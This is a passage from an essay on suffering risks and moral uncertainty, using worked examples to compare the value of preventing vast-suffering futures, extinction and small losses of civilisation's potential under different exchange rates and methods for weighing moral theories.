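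Optimism about human motives also affects the other futures. DiGiovanni argues that people who avoid s-risks may go on to eliminate severe suffering anyway, since health and life satisfaction have improved and people have extended moral concern to more beings. If he is right, the typical future contains less suffering than we might fear, which by itself makes the worst futures a larger share of expected suffering. But if better motives make the vast-suffering future a tenth as likely and also reduce the suffering in all other futures to a tenth, total expected suffering falls to a tenth and the worst future's share hardly changes.

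### Published estimates

80,000 Hours says that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing s-risks, so numerical estimates are unsurprisingly scarce. It doesn't put a number on its own guess, and the Center for Reducing Suffering says in *Non-Negligible* that nobody can calculate the probability precisely.

Aird (2020) collected estimates of existential risks in a public database. It has headings for AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and several other dangers, but none for futures of vast suffering. Even for the better-studied dangers, the estimates differ widely. One person put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 0.05 per cent. Another put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 50 per cent, a thousand times higher, though they may not have meant quite the same thing. Aird warns that many of the estimators had probably seen each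 other's estimates, so even agreement between them would not be strong evidence.

More recent surveys cover digital minds, which several of the routes depend on. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and told participants to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent put the probability of such a mind existing at 20 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100. If the first digital mind were created through machine learning by 2040, the median respondent expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of a billion people within five years.

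Under the same assumption, 52 respondents judged whether the welfare of all digital minds would be positive or negative on balance ten years after the first one. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral, the median answer was 5 and the mean was 4.4. A fifth of respondents expected a negative balance. Some participants mentioned neglect, mistreatment and painful training as reasons for pessimism, while others expected developers to design digital minds to be happy.

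Respondents gave an overall expectation, so that fifth is not a 20 per cent probability of a terrible future. Someone who expects a slightly negative balance might think vast suffering is almost impossible, and someone who expects a positive balance might still be quite worried about it. For example, a person who gives a 95 per cent chance to a welfare of +1 and a 5 per cent chance to −10 has an expectation of +0.45. The survey also covers only the first ten years, and none of its questions was about a future in which most beings suffer severely. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds plausible or important.

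Opinions outside that group can differ greatly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI, including harm to AI systems that may be sentient. According to MIT FutureTech, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for 2025 to 2030. One participant, commenting on AI welfare, called the chance of creating conscious or otherwise morally important systems with current methods "exceedingly low, but it is not zero". The participant warned that in "the 0.0001% case", where systems could suffer, people might instantly cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming.

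Taken literally, 0.0001 per cent is one in a million, 200,000 times lower than the median forecast for digital minds by 2030 in Caviola and Saad's survey. The participant gave no date and may have meant only "very unlikely". But both numbers concern the same basic possibility, and a gap that large shows how little agreement there is about whether machines will be able to suffer, let alone how many would.

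If machines could suffer, the amount of suffering might grow very quickly. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note in *Digital Minds* that electronic circuits are so much faster than brains that a digital mind could perhaps experience many lifetimes in a few hours. They cite a suggestion by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering "could quickly swamp" other suffering. The same speed could also multiply happiness, so it makes extreme outcomes larger but gives no reason to expect suffering rather than happiness.

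Clara cannot tell from these sources whether to give the vast-suffering future a credence of one in a hundred, one in a million or one in a billion. If that future is a million times as bad as the average of the others, as in the example, its share of expected suffering could be anywhere from nearly all to almost none. If it is 10^17 times as bad, its share is nearly all under any of the three credences.

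## When does a risk of vast suffering outweigh a small loss of potential?

Clara doesn't regard an empty star system as a loss, so she has no reason to weigh it against torture. Emma does have a reason, because happiness counts for her. She values a future at H − kS, so each unit of suffering cancels k units of happiness. She would like civilisation to fill all 10^20 star systems and would also like to prevent a future in which everyone endures torture, but she only has enough money for one project.

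### A break-even point

As before, the full utopia is worth 1, extinction 0 and the vast-suffering future −k. The value −k assumes that the vast-suffering future contains as many units of suffering as the utopia contains units of happiness. Suppose a project lowers the probability of the vast-suffering future by d and raises the probability of extinction by the same amount. Expected value then rises by d × k.

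Another project recovers a share e of the utopia that civilisation would otherwise lose, for instance by settling a star system that would have stayed empty. It does some good only if the utopia comes about. If the utopia has probability p, the project is worth p × e. The two projects are equally good when

d = p × e / k.

With p at 0.3, the break-even values of d are as follows.

| Share of the utopia recovered (e) | k = 1 | k = 100 |
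|---|---|---|
| One star system in 10^20 | 3 × 10^-21 | 3 × 10^-23 |
| 1 per cent | 0.003 | 0.00003 |

If Emma is a classical utilitarian, she gives suffering no extra weight, so her k is 1. She should still give up the star system for any project that lowers the probability of vast suffering by more than 3 × 10^-21, which is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 68 times in a row.

Recovering a 1 per cent loss of potential can be worth more than eliminating the risk of vast suffering. At k = 1, a project has to cut the probability of vast suffering by 0.3 percentage points to match that recovery, and the probability may be lower than that to begin with. If it is one in 1,000, eliminating the risk is worth 0.001, while recovering 1 per cent of the utopia is worth 0.003. At k = 100, eliminating the risk is worth 0.1, about 33 times as much as the recovery.

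The other assumptions make less difference. Raising p from 0.3 to 1 slightly more than triples the break-even point. If the probability removed from vast suffering goes to utopia instead of extinction, the gain is d × (1 + k). This halves the break-even point at k = 1 and hardly changes it at k = 100.

### The price of delay

People today can affect how soon their descendants settle space. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), points out that every year of delay means losing the happy lives the universe could have supported during that year. He calls this loss extremely large, given some plausible assumptions.

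A loss that is large in absolute terms may still be a tiny share of potential. Suppose a civilisation that settles space has a billion years to use what it finds there. A year's delay then loses one billionth of the utopia, as much as leaving 10^11 star systems empty for the whole billion years. Raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point is worth 0.01 of the utopia. If settlement is otherwise nearly certain, that gain makes up for a delay of ten million years, and if it has only a 30 per cent chance, for about 33 million. Bostrom therefore tells standard utilitarians to maximise safety, meaning the probability that settlement eventually happens, rather than speed.

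Emma can apply the same reasoning to vast suffering. She would lose 10^-8 of the utopia from a ten-year delay, or 3 × 10^-9 after multiplying by p. At k = 1, she should accept the delay if it lowers the probability of vast suffering by more than 3 × 10^-9. People might use those years to work out how to share resources in space or how to treat digital minds.

This assumes that waiting is otherwise safe. If humanity faced a one in 10,000 chance of extinction each year until it settled space, and settlement ended the danger, waiting ten years would add about 0.1 percentage points to the probability of extinction. Emma could lose far more from that added risk than from the lost decade.

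### Extinction is a large loss

Leaving a star system empty loses one part in 10^20 of the utopia, whereas extinction loses all of it. So Emma can't infer that vast suffering outweighs extinction from the fact that it outweighs small losses. For that, she needs to know k and the probabilities.

Suppose she gives extinction a probability of 20 per cent, the utopia 30 per cent and the vast-suffering future 0.1 per cent. Humanity survives in the remaining futures, but their net value is zero. One project would cut the risk of vast suffering by a tenth, moving 0.01 percentage points of probability to extinction. Another would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth and spread the two percentage points this frees over the futures in which humanity survives, in proportion to their probabilities.

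| k | Cutting the risk of vast suffering by a tenth | Cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0075 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 300 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.0175 |

For a classical utilitarian, the work on extinction is worth about 75 times as much as the other project. The two are worth the same at k = 60. If the probability of the vast-suffering future were only one in a million, they would be worth the same at a k of about 60,000.

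The disagreement is more drastic in the last two rows. Preventing extinction gives humanity a chance of utopia and a smaller chance of hell, so it does good in expectation only if k is less than the chance of utopia divided by the chance of hell, which is 300 here. If k is above 300, Emma should regard humanity's survival as bad in expectation.

Critics of work to prevent extinction doubt that survival is reliably good, even on more moderate views. Defenders of this work expect our descendants to hold values that we would endorse on reflection and to use their technology to promote welfare. The critics reply that people who pursue such values may still create a great deal of extreme suffering along the way. They do not recommend causing extinction, because an attempt could cause other catastrophes and would be a grave breach of cooperation with everyone else. Moral uncertainty also counts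 against it. They would prefer more work on s-risks and on making surviving civilisations better.

People who agree about ethics can still disagree about priorities because they expect different futures. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* sketches three sets of beliefs and the priority that goes with each. Someone who sees a significant chance of very bad futures should try to prevent them. Someone who thinks such futures very unlikely, but expects good ones to vary enormously, may do best by turning moderately good futures into astronomically good ones. Reducing extinction risk looks best to someone who expects either extinction or a moderately good future, and nothing much better or worse. A commenter on the post objects that a high risk of extinction is not itself a reason to work on it, since it also lowers the value of the future, and that the priority should depend on how far anyone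 can reduce the risk.

### Upside-focused and downside-focused views

In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor calls a moral view *downside-focused* if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. An *upside-focused* view gives great importance to bringing about very good futures, such as a utopia with vast numbers of happy people.

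The distinction is partly empirical. Gloor counts a view as upside-focused if people can achieve more by creating good things than by preventing bad ones, even if the view doesn't treat the good things as more important in themselves. Someone with a k of 100 would be upside-focused in practice if she could shift more than 100 times as much probability from extinction to utopia as she could remove from vast suffering. A classical utilitarian could be downside-focused if vast suffering were much easier to prevent than extinction.

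Gloor compares several futures of equal duration. In "business as usual", life continues as it is now, with all suffering confined to Earth. There are also two paradises, one limited to Earth and an astronomical one spread across as many galaxies as possible. In "astronomical suffering", 90 per cent of a vast population suffer at medium intensity and 10 per cent suffer strongly or unbearably, with little or no happiness. Assuming all these futures are equally probable, a view is suffering-focused if it places astronomical suffering further below business as usual than it places the astronomical paradise above it. One planet is negligible next to a civilisation of 10^20 star systems, so Emma would value business as usual at about zero. If she thinks astronomical suffering is as bad as universal torture, she is suffering-focused in this sense whenever k is above 1.

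Gloor also describes a "flawed paradise" in which perhaps 1 per cent of lives are constant misery and most of the others are happy. If the other 99 per cent are all happy, and each life contains one unit of happiness or suffering, this world's value on Emma's scale is 0.99 − 0.01k. At k = 1 that is 0.98, almost as good as the full utopia. At k = 99 it is zero, no better than an empty universe, and at k = 1,000 it is about −9.

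Gloor, like the manager of the Effective Altruism Foundation's fund, wants people to end the misery of the 1 per cent without preventing paradise for the other 99 per cent.

Gloor estimates that a near-ideal future, with close to maximum happiness and some suffering, is about 40 times less likely than all the futures combined in which humanity settles space but achieves much less happiness. That would put p at no more than about 2.4 per cent and lower the break-even point for a 1 per cent loss at k = 1 from 0.003 to about 0.00024. But the formula counts only improvements to the utopia, and many of the lesser futures might also be worth improving. Gloor thinks futures with astronomical suffering are also very unlikely.

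### How large is k?

The exchange rates used are mostly illustrative. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares three utilitarian views in a table that sets the best feasible future at 1 and extinction at 0. The worst feasible future is −1 on two of the views and −10,000 on the third view, which limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

Emma can find her value of k without deciding what a unit of suffering is. Suppose she must choose between an empty universe and a gamble that brings the vast-suffering future with probability x and the full utopia otherwise. The gamble is worth (1 − x) − kx, which is zero when x = 1/(1 + k). Her k is 1 if she would accept any risk of the vast-suffering future below one half, and 100 if she would accept a risk of only up to about 1 per cent.

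Some people have suggested much larger numbers. A participant in one online debate proposed that a future of vast suffering could be more than a million times worse than an existential catastrophe such as extinction, without being a million times less likely, and asked why everyone shouldn't focus on s-risks.

A critic agreed that anyone who really thought vast suffering was a million times as bad as the loss of utopia should be concerned mainly with s-risks. The critic guessed that futures of vast suffering were about 100 times less likely than ordinary existential catastrophes, and that the available projects for preventing them were perhaps ten times less effective. On those guesses, s-risks deserve priority if vast suffering is more than 1,000 times as bad as the loss of utopia, so a ratio of 100 would be too low.

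The critic objected mainly to the ratio itself. Anyone who accepts it should prefer an empty universe to an otherwise certain utopia with a two in a million risk of hell. Few people would find that obvious, though many would hesitate to accept a 10 per cent risk. Someone unsure about the ratio faces a further problem, because the result depends on how she averages over its possible values.

### Is pain cheaper than pleasure?

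The ratio could also be large for an empirical reason. Emma's scale sets the vast-suffering future at −k on the assumption that it contains as much suffering as the other future contains happiness. If the same resources could produce 1,000 times as much suffering as happiness, even a classical utilitarian might judge hell to be 1,000 times as bad as utopia is good.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers computer hardware that feels. He calls it "hedonium" if it is designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" if it is designed to produce as much pain as possible. Let H be the pleasure per joule from hedonium and D the pain per joule from dolorium. A classical utilitarian could estimate the value of settling the galaxy by multiplying the expected amount of hedonium by H and subtracting the expected amount of dolorium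 multiplied by D. Everything else, including all the people and animals on Earth, would be negligible.

Shulman expects H and D to be equal by default, even though the pain of a deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of an orgasm. Evolution explains this difference. An animal loses far more chances to reproduce by dying than it gains by mating once, so natural selection favoured making the pain of injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. Designers of hedonium, by contrast, would make pleasure as intense as possible.

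If he is right, modest goodwill could be enough for a large future to be good. If civilisation devotes 1 per cent of its energy to hedonium and 0.001 per cent to dolorium, there is 1,000 times as much pleasure as pain, and Emma should welcome the result unless her k exceeds 1,000.

A commenter replied that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful mental states might also be more common than pleasant ones. Stimulating nerves easily causes horrific pain, whereas pleasure seems hard to induce. Shulman answered that evolution tied pain to bodily damage, and that artificial minds need not copy the connection. Another commenter suggested that hedonium and dolorium would tend to appear together. If a powerful group wants to create pleasure, its rivals can extort resources from it by threatening to create pain. If nobody powerful cared about either, there might be little of both.

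In the debate about the million-to-one ratio, one participant expected an imbalance because a good future needs many things and a terrible one needs only pain. But friendship, freedom and beauty may be complicated to arrange and still take little extra energy. If so, the complexity of human values makes utopia less likely but no less valuable if it happens, so Emma should lower p and leave k as it is.

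Knutsson (2017) doubts that the question about efficiency is clear enough to answer. He compares it to asking whether a joule could produce more units of fear or of pride. Nobody could say without knowing what those units are, and he thinks pleasure and pain raise the same difficulty. One proposal is to define a unit as the smallest difference a subject can notice. But hardware that produced a great many noticeable differences might not suffer severely in any sense we care about.

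Knutsson adds that Shulman's comparison leaves out the difficulty of creating the hardware. Even if the finished machines were equally efficient, machines for pain might be easier to invent or build. Equal efficiency per joule also concerns total amounts, so the worst pain could still be far more intense than the best pleasure.

The Center for Reducing Suffering questions the basis of the symmetry. If people are mainly driven to satisfy needs and desires rather than to gain positive pleasures, there may be nothing better than being perfectly content. Some Epicureans similarly hold that pleasure reaches its limit when all pain is gone. If pleasure is the only possible good and this account of it is correct, the full utopia is worth no more than an empty universe, and Emma's scale becomes the same as Clara's.

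Perfect symmetry between hedonium and dolorium would not settle how bad the vast-suffering future is either. That future requires most beings to suffer severely, but nobody has to design it for maximum suffering. Let r be the total suffering in the vast-suffering future divided by the total happiness in the utopia. The future's value is then −kr, and the break-even point becomes

d = p × e / (k × r).

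Suppose the utopia consists of hedonium, while hell comes about through neglect and contains only a thousandth as much suffering as the utopia contains happiness. For a classical utilitarian, reducing the probability of hell would do as much good as recovering 1 per cent of the utopia only if d were 3, which is impossible because a probability cannot fall by more than 1. Even preventing a hell that was otherwise certain would do less good than recovering that 1 per cent. Reducing the risk of hell could do more good if an AI system would deliberately maximise suffering and the utopia were filled with ordinary happy people.

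In both cases, the risk of vast suffering still outweighs the loss of a single star system. With r at one thousandth, the break-even change in the probability of hell is only 3 × 10^-18. Disputes about the efficiency of pleasure and pain matter when the loss is 1 per cent of civilisation's potential, or extinction.

### A small flaw can be a large loss

So far the value lost has been proportional to the physical extent of the loss, so losing one star system in 10^20 means losing one part in 10^20 of the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to doubt that this always holds.

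They describe a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people who are free, safe and wonderfully happy, and with minimal suffering. Most people would call this about as good as things could be, but it might be only a tiny fraction as good as a future that filled many galaxies. Its inhabitants might also make errors they never notice, and these could lose most of the possible value even if every atom were in use. They might own digital minds that have a right to freedom, or fill space with beings who feel bliss but have no friends or projects, when friendship and achievement matter more.

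Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors. If there are five factors, each ranging from 0 to 1, a future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth is worth only 0.1. If each factor is equally likely to take any value, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, although the average score is 0.5. A mistake about one factor can remove 90 per cent of utopia's value, and in the break-even formula a risk of vast suffering outweighs a loss that large much less easily than it outweighs a loss of 1 per cent.

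A flaw in a single star system can be just as bad on some views that put an upper limit on value. These views have some intuitive appeal. Nearly everyone would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. A view without a limit could favour the gamble if the better future were large enough.

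The answer depends a lot on how a limited view combines good and bad. One method totals the good things and applies the limit to that total, does the same for the bad things, and subtracts the second result from the first. Suppose x star systems full of good lives are worth x/(1 + x), and x star systems full of misery reduce value by the same amount. One good system is then worth a half, and 10^20 of them are worth almost exactly 1.

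Emptying one of the 10^20 systems then loses about 10^-40 of the possible value, even less than before, while filling it with misery loses half. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, a future can fail to achieve half of what was possible if as little as one resource in 10^22 goes towards bad things.

On this view, the vast-suffering future in Emma's comparison is worth −1, because the limit applies to bad things too. Removing the misery from one star system of the utopia is worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, as much as lowering the probability of universal torture by 15 percentage points. Even the headaches would remove over 99 per cent of the utopia's value, because by Clara's figures they amount to as much suffering as torture in about 460 star systems.

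Moorhouse and MacAskill reject a meaningful limit on how bad a world can be. With such a limit, it could be right to add any amount of misery to a world already close to it for the sake of a small good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) makes the same point with a hell that fills the solar system. A technology would either end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper gives the condition as a chance below 10 per cent, which reverses the inequality.) If badness is capped at a low enough level, we should gamble at much worse odds.

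Suppose, then, that good things have an upper limit and bad things have none, so that every star system full of misery subtracts 0.5, half the value of the utopia. The vast-suffering future is now worth −5 × 10^19. Removing one miserable system is worth only as much as lowering the probability of universal torture by 3 × 10^-21, the first figure in the table of break-even points. One miserable system is still a large loss of potential, but it is negligible compared with universal torture.

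If the utopia has a probability of 30 per cent, this view has the alarming consequence that humanity's survival is bad in expectation when the probability of the vast-suffering future is above about 6 × 10^-21. *Beyond Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion assuming 10^22 star systems, and notes that promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do.

Another method subtracts all the bad things from the good ones before applying the limit. One miserable system among 10^20 hardly matters under this method. But if good and bad were exactly balanced across two million galaxies, adding a single common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also find this result strange.

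The limit might also apply to the value of the whole universe, including alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range, so a star system would again count roughly in proportion to its size. The flaw removes half the utopia's value only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have major problems. Emma has reason to check whether a small flaw is a small loss, but these views give her only weak grounds for treating one miserable star system as the loss of half the utopia's value.

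### Losses of a few per cent

A loss of 1 or 5 per cent of civilisation's potential doesn't depend on any unusual theory of value. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people may be able to influence losses of this size, and that preventing them can be worth as much as reducing existential risk. The paper argues against Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe.

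The rule would be sound if every likely future were either nearly worthless or close to the best, but *Beyond Existential Risk* finds little reason to expect that. Different groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between those extremes. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, the first division could last indefinitely. Advanced AI could also enforce a constitution for as long as civilisation exists. Giving 1 per cent more of the resources to people with better values when space is divided could permanently raise the value of the future by about 1 per cent.

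In the paper's main example, small terrorist groups can now kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also bring permanent authoritarian control and less moral diversity, which would make the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. Under Maxipok, the world government is the better choice.

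To compare the two effects, let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript x marks the values with the action, and b marks them without it. The action's effect on expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

The first term measures the change in existential risk, and the second the change in how good a surviving civilisation is. If K_b is 1, the world government scores 0.01 × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.04, so it does more harm than good even though it eliminates the risk of extinction.

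The formula treats all existential catastrophes as equally worthless, but Emma cares about the difference in value between extinction and universal torture, which is k. Moving a probability d from torture to extinction leaves P and K unchanged, so the formula gives that change no value. Emma should add d × k as a third term.

That term could reverse the conclusion. If the world government also prevented wars that might end in vast suffering, it would break even by lowering the probability of that outcome by 0.04/k, which is 4 percentage points at k = 1 and 0.04 percentage points at k = 100. But a permanent authoritarian government could also make vast suffering more likely, and an increase of 0.04/k would double the harm.

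*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends looking for "grand challenges", which it defines as events where our decisions change the expected value of the future by at least one part in 1,000. With the probabilities Emma used for extinction, the expected value of the future is about 0.3 at k = 1 and 0.2 at k = 100. A danger of vast suffering would therefore qualify as a grand challenge if our decisions could change its probability by about three in 10,000 at k = 1, or two in a million at k = 100.

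## What if we are unsure how much happiness counts?

Clara, David and Emma each know what they value, but Felix doesn't. He finds classical utilitarianism and Clara's suffering-only view equally plausible, so he gives each a credence of one half. He has to decide where to send his money before he can settle the question.

One simple rule is to follow whichever theory seems most likely to be true. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) object that this rule ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone is 60 per cent sure that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent sure that it is as bad as cannibalism. If she only slightly prefers the taste of meat, she should probably avoid eating it.

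The rule's result also depends on how people divide views into separate theories, as Newberry and Ord (2021) point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. If Felix had 10 per cent credence in the suffering-only view and 9 per cent in each of ten versions of utilitarianism with slightly different exchange rates, he would have to act like Clara, even though he would be 90 per cent sure she is wrong.

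### A common scale

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a rule that takes stakes into account. They call the strength of the moral case for an action its choiceworthiness. To find an action's expected choiceworthiness, Felix multiplies its choiceworthiness on each moral theory by his credence in that theory and adds up the results. He then picks the action with the highest total, just as he would if he were unsure about the weather.

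If a unit of suffering is equally bad on both of Felix's theories, a future with happiness H and suffering S is worth

½(H − S) + ½(−S) = ½(H − 2S).

Felix should therefore act like Emma with an exchange rate of 2. More generally, if his credence in classical utilitarianism is c, his exchange rate is 1/c. To reach a rate of 100, he would have to be 99 per cent sure that happiness counts for nothing.

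The two theories may disagree about how bad suffering is, although it is natural to assume that they agree because they differ only about happiness. If a unit of suffering were 1,000 times as bad on the suffering-only view as on the classical one, the exchange rate would be 1,001.

Suppose Felix can pay for only one of three projects. The first recovers one star system in 10^20. The other two are Emma's. One cuts the risk of vast suffering by a tenth, and the other cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. The figures use Emma's probabilities. Preventing extinction also makes the vast-suffering future slightly more likely, so it does harm on the suffering-only view.

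| Project | Classical view | Suffering-only view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover one star system | 3 × 10^-21 | 0 | 1.5 × 10^-21 |
| Cut the risk of vast suffering | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Cut the risk of extinction | 0.0075 | −0.000025 | 0.0037 |

On a common scale, Felix should work on extinction, because that work is worth about 37 times as much as the work on vast suffering. He can rule out the star system project without a common scale, because it does less good than the work on vast suffering on both theories. Choosing between the other two projects is harder, because the theories disagree about which is better.

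### When one theory takes over

Suppose Felix becomes 99 per cent sure of classical utilitarianism and has 1 per cent credence in David's lexical view, on which no amount of happiness outweighs torture. One way to put the two views on a common scale is to treat torture as infinitely bad on David's view. The extinction project makes universal torture slightly more likely, so its expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity. Felix then has to reject it, even if his credence in David's view is only one in a trillion.

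This is the fanaticism problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord illustrate it with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he has a little credence in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. They add that infinite stakes can make expected choiceworthiness undefined, as well as leading to strange advice. This happens with the extinction project if Felix also has some credence in a theory on which letting humanity die out is infinitely wrong, because the project then has infinite stakes in both directions.

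A small credence can have a large effect even when the stakes are finite. If torture is a trillion times as bad on one theory as on classical utilitarianism, a 1 per cent credence in that theory raises Felix's exchange rate to about ten billion.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply mainly that the same problem arises when people are unsure about facts, such as whether an infinitely good heaven exists, and that the best solution in that case will probably work here too. Baker (2024) doubts this reply in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*.

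They also suggest treating a theory like David's as a ranking that doesn't measure *how much* worse one option is than another. Felix can then use the Borda rule from voting theory. On each theory, a project's score is the number of projects ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Felix weights these scores by his credence in each theory and adds them up. With three projects, the scores run from −2 to 2, so a theory with 1 per cent credence can raise or lower a project's total by at most 0.02.

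Felix could instead match the theories by assuming that they agree about torture rather than happiness. Happiness would then matter as much as torture on the classical view and only break ties on David's. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord find this comparison less natural but would give it some credence. In Felix's example, the extinction project goes ahead if his credence in this version of classical utilitarianism is at least one 299th of his credence in David's view. But the result then depends on two theories he hardly believes, while the version of classical utilitarianism he believes most can only break ties.

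In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) accepts that extreme theories determine what we should do, at least when we are unsure whether value has an upper limit. Suppose Felix thinks a limit is as likely as not. Given a choice between ten billion units of value if there is no limit and 50,000 units if there is one, he should prefer the ten billion. If there is no limit, he should also prefer a minute chance of infinite value to the ten billion units. So it seems he should prefer that minute chance to the 50,000 units.

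A commenter, Michael O'Connor, objected that this treats value as something people can count on one scale, like apples. The blogger replied that the argument requires no shared units, only a judgement that some outcome under one theory is better than some outcome under the other. Felix may be unable to make that judgement, since it also compares the theories. The blogger also doubts that the argument extends to theories that value very different things, such as duties and happiness.

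### Two ways of averaging

Even with finite stakes, Felix can get very different answers from the same credences. Suppose he now gives equal credence to exchange rates of 1 and 1,000,000.

He might assume that a unit of happiness is worth the same on both views. The average is then

½(H − S) + ½(H − 1,000,000S) ≈ H − 500,000S,

which gives an exchange rate of about 500,000. Or he might assume that a unit of suffering is equally bad on both views. Happiness is then worth a millionth as much on the second view as on the first, and the average is

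½(H − S) + ½(H/1,000,000 − S) ≈ ½(H − 2S),

which gives an exchange rate of about 2. Felix has changed nothing except the unit he holds fixed.

Philosophers call this a two-envelope problem, after a puzzle about two sealed envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. If yours holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2. That averages 1.25x, so apparently you should swap. But the same reasoning would make you swap if you held the other envelope. The mistake is to use the amount in your envelope as the unit of measurement when you don't know how large that amount is.

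Felix could also assume that the gap between utopia and universal torture is the same on both views. This is equivalent to averaging the risks of torture he could accept on each view for a chance of utopia. The risk is a half on one view and about one in a million on the other, so the average is about a quarter, which corresponds to an exchange rate of 3.

| What the two views agree on | Exchange rate | Cut in the risk of vast suffering that matches a 1 per cent loss | Is humanity's survival good in expectation? |
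|---|---|---|---|
| A unit of happiness | About 500,000 | 6 × 10^-9 | No |
| A unit of suffering | About 2 | 0.0015 | Yes |
| The gap between utopia and universal torture | About 3 | 0.001 | Yes |

The third column uses Emma's break-even formula with a 30 per cent chance of utopia. How Felix should spend his money depends heavily on which row he chooses, but in every row a very small cut in the risk of vast suffering outweighs a single star system.

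Sometimes there is a reason to prefer one row. Someone who knows what happiness is like but has never felt extreme pain might be sure how good happiness is but unsure how bad such pain is, which supports fixing the unit of happiness. Someone who suspects that pleasure is only relief from pain is instead unsure how good happiness is, which supports fixing the unit of suffering.

Felix has both doubts, so he might split his credence between the two ways of matching the views. But the average exchange rate then depends, again, on which view he holds fixed. It is about 333,000 if he holds the first view fixed and rescales the second, and about 3 if he holds the second fixed and rescales the first.

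MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a similar difficulty in comparing total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism, which counts only the average. If we assume the stakes are equal under both theories in a world with one person, then in our world they are far higher under the total view, which therefore determines nearly every choice. If we assume they are equal in a world with 10^100 people, the average view does so instead.

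### Giving each theory an equal say

If there is no fact about how two theories compare, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Felix should give each one influence in proportion to his credence in it. One way to do this, proposed by Ted Lockhart, is to treat the gap between the best and worst options as equal on every theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object with the case of Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism with limits on value. On that form of utilitarianism, the worst possible act is forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If the two gaps are equal, lying is as bad under the ban as that act is under utilitarianism, so even with 1 per cent credence in the ban, Sophie must not lie to a murderer to save her family.

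They prefer to equalise the variance, a measure of how far the scores spread around their average. For each theory, Felix works out the average score of his options, subtracts it from every score and divides by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). He then averages each option's results across theories, weighted by his credences. The figures for his three projects are as follows.

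| Project | Classical view | Suffering-only view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover one star system | −0.72 | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Cut the risk of vast suffering | −0.69 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Cut the risk of extinction | 1.41 | −0.93 | 0.24 |

Felix should now work on preventing vast suffering. On a common scale, far less was at stake on the suffering-only view than on the classical one, because a future with vast suffering was so unlikely. Equalising the variance removes that difference. It also stops a lexical theory with 1 per cent credence from determining his choice by itself, if he scores each project on that theory by its effect on the risk of torture and uses everything else only to break ties.

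However, Felix's decision depends on the star system being an option, even though it is worse on both theories than the work on vast suffering. Without it, the two remaining projects score 1 and −1 on one theory and −1 and 1 on the other, so they tie. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that Felix could avoid this dependence by measuring the spread only among options that no other option beats on every theory.

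The result can also depend on how he lists his options. If two charities offer identical projects against vast suffering and he counts them separately, the extinction project comes out ahead. To prevent this, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give each option a size, so that two copies of a project share the weight of one.

### Bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply bargaining theory to moral uncertainty. Felix imagines a representative for each moral theory who tries to get the best deal by that theory's standards. The mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for what two bargainers should agree on, and Felix can use a version of it that takes account of his credences.

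1. He chooses a disagreement point, which is what each representative gets if there is no deal.
2. For each project, and each lottery between projects, he works out how much each representative gains compared with the disagreement point.
3. He raises each gain to the power of his credence in that theory and multiplies the results.
4. He picks the project or lottery with the largest product.

With gains u₁ − d₁ and u₂ − d₂ and credences p₁ and p₂, he maximises

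(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

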